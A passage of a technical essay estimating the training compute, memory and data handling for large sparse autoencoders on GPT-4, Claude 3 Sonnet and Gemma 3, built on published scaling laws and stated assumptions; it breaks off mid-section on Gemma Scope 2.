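*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. Its training activations came from the residual stream at one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where the team expected to find many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. GPT-4 processed text in sequences of only 64 tokens, compared with 1,024 for Gemma Scope. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, because 64 tokens may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

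OpenAI used batches of 131,072 activations in most of its experiments, 32 times the size of Gemma Scope's. At that size, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps. OpenAI split the largest autoencoder into 512 shards. At the end of training, 7% of that autoencoder's latents were dead, meaning they had not activated for 10 million tokens.

Gao and colleagues write that they lacked the compute to train the 16-million-latent network to convergence, so they left it out of the series of converged autoencoders they used to fit one of their scaling laws. Compute therefore limited training to 40 billion tokens, and convergence would have required more.

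OpenAI has not disclosed the length n of GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's parameter count or the total FLOP of the run. The estimates below assume that n is between 8,000 and 16,000. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives 12,288 for the largest version of GPT-3, which is near the middle of that range. The estimates also assume that "16 million" means 2^24, or 16.8 million, since the team's other widths are powers of two.

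### TopK and the search for the right sparsity

The GPT-4 autoencoder uses the TopK function, which keeps only the K largest latents for each token:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is the offset that the decoder adds back. The loss is just the reconstruction error and needs no sparsity penalty, because the activation function fixes the number of active latents.

TopK lets a team set the number of active latents in advance, which affects the compute budget as well as the quality of the result. Gemma Scope had to train about five autoencoders per site with different penalties λ, and could only find out afterwards how many latents each one kept active. A team using TopK still needs one run for each value of K it wants to study, unless it uses Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK variant. This adds a second reconstruction error, computed with 4K active latents and weighted by one-eighth.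 The autoencoder then works at any sparsity, with a slightly larger error at K itself than a network trained for K alone. A project as large as Gemma Scope could in principle avoid most of its repeated runs this way, although nobody has published a suite of that size trained with Multi-TopK.

TopK has a drawback, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Every token gets exactly K latents, whether its activation is simple or complicated.

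### Six multiplications reduced to one

The rule of 12Mn FLOP per token adds up six matrix multiplications of 2Mn FLOP each. With only K latents active, five of them can skip nearly all of their work:

| Operation | Dense FLOP per token | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward pass | 2Mn | 2Mn |
| Decoder, forward pass | 2Mn | 2Kn |
| Gradient of the decoder weights | 2Mn | 2Kn |
| Gradient of the latents | 2Mn | 2Kn |
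| Gradient of the encoder weights | 2Mn | 2Kn |
| Gradient of the offset b_pre | 2Mn | 2Mn / batch size |
| **Total** | **12Mn** | **about 2Mn** |

The encoder's forward pass is dense, but the decoder needs only the K columns of W_dec for the active latents. In the backward pass, the error signal reaches only those K latents, so only their encoder rows and decoder columns receive a gradient. The offset's gradient is a sum over the whole batch, so the program can add up the signals from all tokens first and then multiply by the encoder matrix once per batch.

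Gao and colleagues wrote two main GPU routines, or kernels. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. The other computes selected entries of the product of two dense matrices, which the gradient of the latents requires. For K = 128 and 16.8 million latents, each sparse operation takes 1/131,072 of the arithmetic of its dense version.

The theoretical saving is therefore up to sixfold. The team found that the encoder's forward pass did take much of the compute in practice. They also report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, which is more than the difference in arithmetic alone would explain.

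In wide autoencoders, many latents stop activating early in training and never recover. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI saw up to 90% of latents die, and Anthropic's 34-million-latent autoencoder ended with only about 12 million alive. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. AuxK trains the most strongly responding dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the part of the activation that the K active latents missed. It adds only about 10% to the compute because both losses use the same forward pass through the encoder. With these measures, about 15.6 million of the latents were still in use at the end of training.

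### The cost in node-hours

For n = 8,000, the encoder's forward pass takes:

2 × 16.8 million × 8,000 = 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token

2.7 × 10^11 × 40 billion tokens = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The table gives this figure and the dense one for both ends of the assumed range of n. All entries are estimates.

| | n = 8,000 | n = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 270 billion | 540 billion |
| Encoder forward pass only | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
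| Frontier node-hours | 3,900 to 39,000 | 7,800 to 78,000 |
| All six multiplications dense | 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Frontier node-hours | 23,000 to 230,000 | 47,000 to 470,000 |

By these estimates, the sparse kernels saved between 5.4 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.9 to 1.7 times the compute of all of Gemma Scope. The run might have needed most of a 500,000-node-hour INCITE award without them, but with them it stays below INCITE's informal minimum of 100,000 node-hours, even at the slow end of the estimated speed range. Including AuxK would raise the sparse-kernel estimates by about a tenth.

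The actual compute used must lie between the figures in the sparse and dense rows, and was probably close to the sparse figure on OpenAI's hardware. A team on Frontier would have to write and tune equivalent kernels for AMD's GPUs to get the same result. With ordinary dense code, it would use up to six times as much compute.

### Fitting the autoencoder on 64 nodes

Frontier has eight dies per node, so 512 shards with one die each would take up 64 nodes, or 0.65% of the machine. Gao and colleagues combined sharding with data parallelism, so their run may have used several copies of the 512 shards. A single copy would use fewer nodes but need more memory per die, because each die would process the full batch.

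Each die would hold 32,768 latents, with their encoder rows and decoder columns. It would need memory for the weights and four more arrays of the same size: the gradients, Adam's two running averages, and the exponential moving average of the weights that the team kept.

The encoder's pre-activations, its raw outputs before TopK, take more space than any one of these copies. There is one pre-activation for each latent on each token, so a batch of 131,072 tokens and 32,768 latents produces 4.3 billion numbers per die. The die must also hold the batch of input activations and a reconstruction of the same size.

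| Memory per die, 32-bit numbers (estimates) | n = 8,000 | n = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.1 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 4.2 GB | 8.4 GB |
| Moving average of the weights | 2.1 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Gradients | 2.1 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Pre-activations | 17.2 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 8.4 GB | 16.8 GB |
| **Total** | **36 GB** | **55 GB** |

A die has 64 GB of memory, so the run fits, though little memory is left at the larger activation length. A team that ran short could split each batch into parts and sum the gradients, or save 8.6 GB by storing the pre-activations in BF16.

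On 64 nodes, training would take between 2.5 days (at the fast rate with n = 8,000) and 51 days (at the slow rate with n = 16,000).

Communication between GPUs could slow the run further. Autoencoders have so few layers that the usual ways of spreading a large model over many GPUs do not apply. Gao and colleagues rule out pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a few consecutive layers, and FSDP. They used sharding instead, and large batches were important for keeping its overhead down. Because each die holds only some of the 16.8 million latents, the dies have to exchange candidates for every token to find the K largest.

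An exact solution is for each shard to select its own K largest latents, which together must include the K largest overall. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes this scheme for transcoders. The shards first exchange only the candidates' scores, find the cutoff for each token, and then share the values and positions of the latents above it. If too many latents are active, the program switches back to dense multiplication because sparse kernels lose their advantage at high density.

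With 512 shards and K = 128, the scores would total 65,536 numbers per token, or 34 GB per batch. A Frontier node would need at least a third of a second to receive them over its 100 GB/s connection, while the arithmetic of a training step takes only about 0.7 seconds on 64 nodes at the fast rate with n = 8,000. OpenAI's team avoided most of this traffic by truncating each shard's list to a capacity factor of 2, roughly twice its even share of the top K. This can drop a few of the true top-K latents when one shard holds unusually many of them.

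Reading activations from disk would be a smaller problem than for Gemma Scope, because the GPT-4 autoencoder does about twenty times as much arithmetic on each number it reads. The 40 billion activations would fill 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes as 32-bit numbers. At the fast rate, 64 nodes would together read about 6 GB/s, or 0.09 GB/s per node. A node training one of Gemma Scope's 131K-wide autoencoders would need 1.9 GB/s.

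### Running GPT-4 itself

These figures exclude the compute needed to extract activations from GPT-4, which depends on the model's unpublished parameter count. A forward pass that stops five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 takes about 2 × 5/6 = 1.7 FLOP per active parameter per token. Every 100 billion active parameters would therefore add 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP over 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 node-hours at the fast rate.

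Extracting activations from GPT-4 would take as much compute as the encoder if GPT-4 used between 160 billion parameters per token (for n = 8,000) and 320 billion (for n = 16,000). If it used more, running GPT-4 would take more compute than training the widest autoencoder OpenAI has published for it. Gemma Scope could spread the compute for extraction over hundreds of autoencoders. OpenAI also trained a few narrower autoencoders on GPT-4, which could have used the same activations, but the saving would have been small next to the compute for 40 billion tokens for one network.

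### Loss against compute

Gao and colleagues studied two ways of deciding how long to train. In the first, a team has a fixed amount of compute and chooses the width and number of tokens that minimize reconstruction error. In the second, it fixes the width and trains until the error stops improving.

For the first, the conference version of the paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, gives this fit for GPT-4:

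L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. C is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's pretraining compute, so outsiders cannot convert the plot's horizontal axis into FLOP. If pretraining took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a round number chosen for illustration, the autoencoder's 1 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be 0.05 to 0.1% of it.

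The exponent is small, so extra compute brings modest gains. In the fit, raising C from 10^-7 to 10^-5 lowers the error from 0.31 to 0.24. Ten times the compute reduces the second term by 18%, and halving it takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. An error of 0.09 would remain even with unlimited compute. Gao and colleagues did not expect this at first, because a wide enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything. They suggest that part of the activation may be close to unstructured noise, which an autoencoder learns extremely slowly.

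The OpenAI researchers also have doubts about this way of choosing a budget. Wider autoencoders reach a low error more easily, but the goal is useful latents, so a low error for a given amount of compute may not mean a better result. To measure quality, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions and let the model continue from there. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By that measure, the reconstructions were still missing much of what GPT-4 represents at this layer.

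### What ten times the latents would cost

The number of training tokens needed for convergence grew as about M^0.65 for GPT-4 and M^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where M is the number of latents. The encoder's compute per token is proportional to M, so total compute for GPT-4 grows as about M^1.65. Ten times the latents would need about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute.

| Estimates | 16.8 million latents | 168 million latents |
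|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 billion | 180 billion |
| Encoder FLOP | 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^22 | 4.8 to 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Frontier node-hours | 3,900 to 78,000 | 170,000 to 3.5 million |
| Frontier nodes, at the same memory per die | 64 | 640 |

At the fast rate, such a run would fit easily within a single INCITE award, but at the slow rate it would exceed the largest awards expected for 2027. Extraction compute would grow only 4.5-fold, so its share of the total would fall to a tenth of its previous value.

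This extrapolation starts from a run that had not converged, so a fully trained network would take more compute. The conference version reports how many tokens autoencoders with 2,048 to 65,536 latents took to converge at various learning rates. The largest set of counts, which by the trend belongs to the widest of these, runs from 2.0 to 7.9 billion. Scaling those counts up as M^0.65 gives about 74 to 290 billion tokens for 16.8 million latents, two to seven times what OpenAI used. The same factor would apply to the wider network. These figures are rough because the token count depends on the learning rate and, as Gao and colleagues warn, the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4.

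The trend must also break down at some width, because tokens grow more slowly than latents, which leaves fewer tokens to train each latent. The GPT-4 run had about 2,400 tokens per latent, and a network with ten times as many latents would have about 1,100. Gao and colleagues note that this ratio would eventually approach zero, so beyond some width the number of tokens has to grow at least as fast as M, and total compute at least as fast as M^2.

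The gain in reconstruction would be small. For converged autoencoders on GPT-4 the team fitted a formula in both width and sparsity:

L(M, K) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln K ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

With K = 128, the formula gives an error of about 0.23 at 16.8 million latents and 0.21 at 168 million. These values are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted to much narrower networks. The second term, which does not depend on width, accounts for 0.18 of the error at both sizes. Reconstruction would therefore hardly improve, and the main reason to use 45 times the compute would be to find rarer and more specific latents.

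### Cheaper encoders

Once sparse kernels are in use, any further reduction in training compute has to come from the encoder's forward pass. Gao and colleagues mentioned the most obvious approach, which is to borrow the mixture-of-experts design from language models.

The Switch autoencoder, introduced by Mudide, Engels and colleagues in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), consists of N small TopK autoencoders, called experts, and a router, which is a matrix with one row per expert. The router picks one expert for each activation, and only that expert's encoder runs. At a fixed total width, this reduces both the dense multiplication and the memory for pre-activations by a factor of N. An extra loss term encourages the router to send the same number of activations to every expert, which keeps all the hardware in use.

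Mudide et al. tested Switch autoencoders mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 768-dimensional activations, using about 820 million tokens per run. Switch autoencoders often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK ones with about a tenth of the compute. With 24,576 latents in total and up to 128 experts, they used up to 128 times fewer FLOP per activation while matching an older type of autoencoder that uses a sparsity penalty instead of TopK.

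The Switch autoencoder needs more memory than TopK to reach the same error, because it reconstructs worse at equal width and so needs more latents and more weights. One reason is that concepts that occur together in some texts and apart in others can't be divided cleanly among experts, so several experts learn the same latent. Mudide and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of the decoder's directions had a near-copy elsewhere in the network, while the TopK autoencoders had none. The gap in quality narrowed as the networks grew, which is encouraging for very wide ones, but 16 million latents is far outside the range they tested. The method also did worse on attention and MLP outputs than on the residual stream.

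On a machine like Frontier, routing could also reduce communication between dies. If each die held complete experts, an activation would have to reach only one die instead of all 512, and the dies would not have to exchange TopK candidates. Nobody has published a measurement of this at GPT-4's scale.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) introduces KronSAE, which uses a smaller encoder matrix. KronSAE divides the latents into h groups, or heads. Each head computes two short lists of intermediate values, of lengths a and b, and combines every entry of the first with every entry of the second to form a × b latents. Each latent is the square root of the product of its two entries if both are positive, and zero otherwise, so it works like a logical AND. The encoder matrix then has h(a + b) rows instead of hab.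 With a = b = 4, the encoder computes 8 intermediate values for every 16 latents and needs half the arithmetic.

In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's FLOP by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The time for a complete training step also rose more slowly with KronSAE than with a TopK autoencoder as the activation vectors got longer. The widest networks had 65,536 latents, and most runs used only 250 million tokens. KronSAE would need fewer weights, but it would not reduce the 17 GB of pre-activations on each Frontier die, because it still computes a value for every latent before choosing the largest. With eight experts, a Switch autoencoder with KronSAE encoders matched the plain Switch version in most configurations and beat it in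 some.

Neither method reduces the compute needed to extract activations from GPT-4. If GPT-4 had enough parameters that extraction took as much compute as the encoder, cutting the encoder's compute to a tenth would lower the total by only 45%.

Some recent work uses more compute in the encoder to obtain better latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several designs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. It lists the relative compute for TopK as 4.7 to encode an activation and 28.3 to train on it, the same ratio of six as between 2Mn and 12Mn. Matching pursuit, a classical method, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next. Training with it takes about ten times as much compute as with TopK, and training with the paper's own method takes about twelve times as much. With these two methods, the dense estimate for the GPT-4 run would grow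 to between 6 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a single multiplication followed by a cutoff is too simple to find the right latents, even with a good decoder. Its encoder makes five passes, each using an additional learned matrix S to correct the previous choice of latents. The encoder computes the large product of W_enc and the activation only once, so the extra arithmetic depends on the form of S. If S linked every latent to every other, it would have M^2 entries for M latents. At 16.8 million latents that is 2.8 × 10^14 numbers, or about 1,100 TB in 32-bit format, more than a fifth of Frontier's total GPU memory.

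## Anthropic's autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's widest autoencoder has twice as many latents as OpenAI's, but the company disclosed less about the run. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. It gives their widths but not the number of training tokens or the length of the activation vectors, so outsiders can only put bounds on the compute. Dense training of the widest autoencoder took between 3 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1,200 to 470,000 Frontier node-hours. The low end would take a few hundred nodes a few hours, and the high end would use almost all of a 500,000-node-hour INCITE award.

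### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

The three autoencoders have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, which Anthropic calls features. They read the residual stream at one layer, halfway through the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than the MLP layer, so the autoencoders take less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to hold abstract concepts. The training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data. It contained no images or chat-formatted text, and each autoencoder went through its data once.

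On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The share of dead latents rose with width, from about 2% in the narrowest autoencoder to 35% in the next and 65% in the widest. Templeton and colleagues tested for dead latents on 10 million tokens, the same number OpenAI used. An average live latent in the widest autoencoder would activate up to about 250 times in that many tokens, so the test should separate most live latents from dead ones.

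Dead latents still use compute in dense training, because the program multiplies by their rows and columns anyway. By the end of the widest run, nearly two-thirds of the matrix arithmetic went to latents that never activated. OpenAI finished with more live latents with an autoencoder half as wide. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the problem. The January 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, describes two such changes. One is a small penalty that pulls inactive latents back towards activating, and the other sets each latent's starting offset so that about 10,000 latents activate on every token at first.

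Templeton and colleagues left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on certain plots, citing safety and competition. They also did not publish the number of training steps, either in the original paper or in a later edition that describes the runs in the same terms.

### Sizing the widest run

The team did not choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run by trial and error at full size. It first fitted scaling laws to smaller runs. With the activation length and batch size fixed, compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps:

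C ∝ M × S

For a fixed compute budget C, doubling the number of latents M means halving the number of training steps S. An autoencoder with too few latents leaves out many concepts, and one trained for too few steps does not learn to use the latents it has. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders at many combinations of M and S and found the combination with the lowest training loss for each budget.

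With the best combination of latents (M) and steps (S), the loss fell roughly as a power of compute. The best M and S also grew as powers of compute, M somewhat faster than S. Since their product is the budget, the exponent for M must be a little above one half. With a hundred times the compute, the best run would have more than ten times the latents and less than ten times the steps. The team warned that this split might change at larger budgets.

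The sweep used one learning rate, so the team then looked for the best learning rate at several compute budgets. The best rate fell as a power of compute, and they extrapolated that trend to the large runs. They then tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss. Any full-size run in that last sweep would add to the project's compute, and Anthropic does not say how many there were.

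This method depends on whether the training loss is a good guide to quality. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tended to go with interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

### Bounds on the compute

Calculating compute at 12Mn FLOP per token requires the activation length n as well as the width M. One outsider guesses that n is about 8,000, by comparison with open models of around 70 billion parameters. Others have suggested 12,000, by analogy with GPT-3, and an upper limit of 30,000. The estimates below use 8,000. Compute is proportional to n, so 12,000 would raise them by half and 30,000 would nearly quadruple them.

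For the token count, the estimates run from 1 billion to the 40 billion that OpenAI used on GPT-4.

| Latents | Still live at the end | Dense training FLOP | Frontier node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | 1.0 × 10^20 to 4.0 × 10^21 | 37 to 15,000 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | 4.0 × 10^20 to 1.6 × 10^22 | 150 to 58,000 |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 3.2 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^23 | 1,200 to 470,000 |

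Neither end of the token range is a hard limit. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, published a month before the Sonnet results, comes closest to giving a step count for the Sonnet runs. It calls 200,000 steps a reasonable default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations. That makes 0.4 to 0.8 billion tokens, less than the lower bound in the table. At 0.4 billion tokens, the widest autoencoder would take about 480 node-hours at the fast rate.

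Anthropic may not have used these defaults on Sonnet. The team says it varied the number of steps according to scaling laws, and its listed results come from models with one or four layers. It also reports less than 1% dead latents with this set-up and no problems at widths up to several million. But the 4-million-latent Sonnet autoencoder ended with 35% dead, so training on Sonnet went differently.

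The upper bound could also be too low. Anthropic's engineers had stored 100 billion activations for an earlier project on a much smaller model. Training the widest Sonnet autoencoder on that many would have taken 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or between 120,000 and 1.2 million node-hours.

Code that skips inactive latents would lower all of these figures by up to a factor of six, as OpenAI's did, but Anthropic does not say whether it used such code. Skipping would also save less compute at the start of a run, because the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's April set-up rises from zero to full strength over the first 5% of the steps, and the number of active latents can be large until then.

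Extracting activations from Sonnet would add little to the compute needed to train the widest autoencoder. Running the model only to its halfway point takes about one FLOP per active parameter per token, while dense training of the autoencoder takes 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Extraction would take as much compute as training only if Sonnet used 3.2 trillion parameters per token, or 540 billion if the training code were fully sparse.

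### Which disclosures would narrow the range

The highest node-hour figure for the widest autoencoder is 400 times the lowest. The token count accounts for a factor of 40 and the conversion band for a factor of 10, so knowing the number of tokens would narrow the range most. Calculating that number from the number of steps would also require the batch size, which Anthropic raised from at most 4,096 in April 2024 to 32,768 by January 2025. A run of 200,000 steps would cover 0.8 billion tokens at a batch size of 4,096 and 6.6 billion at 32,768.

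Publishing the activation length would remove a further uncertainty of up to a factor of about four, but it would also reveal something about the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing only the total FLOP. Outsiders could not calculate the activation length from that total without knowing the number of tokens, and the only remaining uncertainty would be the tenfold range in converting FLOP to node-hours. Google DeepMind disclosed compute in this way when it compared Gemma Scope with GPT-3, though for an open model.

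### Shuffling the activations

The activations have to be shuffled before training, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and an autoencoder trained on them in sequence would learn patterns that depend on the order. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled Gemma Scope's activations within buckets of about a million. Anthropic shuffled its whole data set, which is much harder when the data does not fit in one computer's memory.

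*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes Anthropic's first method for shuffling the data, which was quick to write but scaled badly. The engineers generated one random order for the whole data set and split the work among K jobs. Each job read all of the data but wrote out only its own 1/K share of the shuffled result, so the total amount of reading grew with both the number of jobs and the size of the data set. Shuffling took hours at first and later days. By the time of the earlier project, on a small transformer, the data set had reached 100 TB, or 100 billion activations of 1 KB each.

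The engineers then adopted a method with several passes, extending an idea from a blog post:

1. Each of N jobs reads a different 1/N of the data and shuffles it in memory.
2. It writes the result as K files.
3. The first files from all N jobs together make up the first 1/K of the final order, the second files make up the next 1/K, and so on.
4. Each of these groups still needs its own shuffle, but it is K times smaller than the original data set.
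5. If a group fits in one machine's memory, one job shuffles it and finishes. Otherwise the group goes through another pass.

In Anthropic's example, a job holds 100 GB in memory and writes a hundred 1 GB files. One pass can then shuffle 100 GB, two passes 10 TB, three 1 PB and four 100 PB.

On a machine like Frontier, the difference between the two methods could decide whether a project is feasible. At 32 bits per number, 40 billion activations of length 8,000 take up 1.28 PB. With the first method and 100 GB per job, 12,800 jobs would each read the full 1.28 PB. Even at the 100 GB/s limit of each node's connection, that would take an estimated 45,000 node-hours, about as many as training at the fast rate. With four passes, the second method would read the data set four times and write it four times, which would take about 28 node-hours at the same speed. A real file system would be slower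 in both cases.

Anthropic had another data problem after training, when researchers needed example texts for every latent. The engineers searched 100 million tokens for the places where each latent activated most strongly, plus a random sample of others. Running the widest encoder over that many tokens would take an estimated 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 20 to 200 node-hours. Fetching the surrounding text was harder, because the examples for any group of latents were scattered across the whole data set. The engineers added a pass that read the activations in order and saved the data needed for each group of latents in a separate file.

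### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues also tested how the number of latents affected which concepts the autoencoders represented. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing ones that a single unambiguous word can express. They estimated how often each word occurs in the training data and checked whether each autoencoder had a latent for the concept. Wider autoencoders had latents for rarer concepts.

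An autoencoder was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the three Sonnet autoencoders, the thresholds were around one in 1 million, one in 2.7 million and one in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for all three nearly coincided. By this relation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

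Wider autoencoders also split concepts that narrower ones already represented. The narrowest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the widest had eleven, each more specific. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest autoencoder. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that lacks its own latent, since several broader latents can together pick it out.

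Templeton and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder must see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of latents. Finding concepts ten times rarer would then take ten times the live latents, ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute. The fixed number is unknown. A concept just common enough for the widest autoencoder to learn would have appeared about 85 times in 1 billion training tokens, or 3,400 times in 40 billion. Knowing the run's token count would give this number, which other teams could use to plan their own data sets.

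Whether an autoencoder learns a latent for a concept could depend on how often the concept appears in the autoencoder's training text or in Sonnet's pretraining data. The team could not tell which, because the two datasets were so similar. If the frequency in the autoencoder's text matters, a team interested in one subject could add documents about that subject and avoid much of the extra width. Adding documents would not help if only the frequency in the pretraining data matters.

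### The cost of a complete dictionary

In its announcement of the results, Anthropic called finding a full set of features with its current methods "cost-prohibitive", because this would take vastly more compute than training the model did. Templeton and colleagues similarly called covering all layers untenable. They had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains, and were not sure that the question has an answer.

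Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a rough minimum for the number of features in Claude in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The team had found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Since each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, he expects at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, and probably more.

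Under the rule above, an autoencoder with a hundred times as many live latents would need 10,000 times the compute. With the same share of dead latents, it would have 3.4 billion latents in total and take 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train for a single layer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing use in AI, estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, and Sonnet's own training probably took less.

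Two things could reduce the compute needed to train the dictionary. The number of training tokens may grow more slowly than the number of latents (M), as it did in OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4, where compute grew as about M^1.65. A hundredfold increase in latents would then take about 2,000 times the compute. Sparse kernels could reduce compute by up to another factor of six. The table shows estimates with neither reduction and with both, for one layer and for 80 layers, the depth of a typical open model with activations of about 8,000 numbers.

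| A hundred times the live latents | FLOP | Multiple of Claude 3 Opus's training | Time on all of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, neither saving | 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^27 | 2 to 80 | 49 days to 54 years |
| One layer, both savings | 1.1 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^25 | 0.07 to 2.7 | 39 hours to 1.8 years |
| 80 layers, neither saving | 2.6 × 10^27 to 1.0 × 10^29 | 160 to 6,400 | 11 to 4,300 years |
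| 80 layers, both savings | 8.6 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^27 | 5 to 210 | 4 months to 140 years |

Anthropic's statement holds for the whole model in every case, though only by a factor of five with both savings and the lowest token count. It is less certain for one layer, where a complete dictionary might take less compute than training the model did.

Using all of Frontier would not change this. A full year would provide at most 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3 Opus. That could be enough for one layer, but it would cover all 80 only near the low end of the last row's range, with the fewest tokens and both savings working perfectly. Even then, the work would take 31 million node-hours, more than fifteen times the largest award INCITE expects to make for 2027.

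Memory would be less of an obstacle than arithmetic. The weights, gradients and Adam's running averages for 3.4 billion latents would take up about 860 TB, or 17% of Frontier's GPU memory. Storing one layer's activations at 32 bits would take 3 to 130 PB, assuming the token count grows in proportion to the number of latents. The upper figure is several times the 20 PiB that Google DeepMind used for all of Gemma Scope.

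Templeton and colleagues conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. They suggest autoencoders that need less compute, for example by using a mixture of experts, which Mudide and colleagues later tried at small scale. They also suggest learning rare features from less data by training on gradients as well as activations. A gradient measures how much each number in an activation affects the language model's prediction, so the loss can favour latents that strongly affect only a few predictions. Anthropic's researchers tried this briefly on a one-layer model, and at first glance the latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones.

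Using the gradients would roughly triple the compute needed for extraction, because the program would have to run the language model to the end and then carry the error signal back to the middle layer, instead of stopping halfway. For very wide autoencoders, where extraction is a small part of the total, the extra compute would be worthwhile if it reduced the number of tokens even slightly. Olah thinks methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient are possible but very uncertain, and that without them it may not be possible to extract the rarest features.

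## Gemma Scope 2 and dictionaries that span layers

Anthropic called it untenable to cover every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, but Google DeepMind has covered every layer of a model family, using smaller models and much narrower autoencoders. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and transcoders for all five sizes of its open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports over 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes (PB) of stored data, five times the storage of the first Gemma Scope, but gives no compute total. The parameter count suggests about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, but the list of released networks suggests roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 75,000 to 750,000 Frontier node-hours.

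### What the team trained

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders at every layer of every model, on the same three sites as in the first suite. Each has 16,384 or 262,144 latents, at two levels of sparsity. Every layer also has transcoders at the same widths and sparsities. Half of the transcoders have a skip connection, an extra matrix that passes a linear function of the input straight to the output, so the latents only have to model the rest. At four layers of each model, the team trained networks at more widths and sparsities, with up to a million latents on the residual stream.

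Instead of the first suite's fixed penalty for each active latent, McDougall and colleagues used one that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen target. This should reduce the number of trial runs but may not eliminate them. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from ByteDance, tried the same kind of penalty on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and ended with 452 active latents per token. The target was lower, but the penalty fades near the target and the count stalled above it. The training also required a search for a value of λ that did not kill too many latents.

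Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, in which the first latents in the list have to give a reasonable reconstruction without the later ones. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for American cities might not activate on New York if another latent represents that city.

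### From parameters to FLOP

Neither the technical paper nor the model cards give a token count. If every network saw 8 billion tokens, as most did in the first suite, the announced trillion parameters would take:

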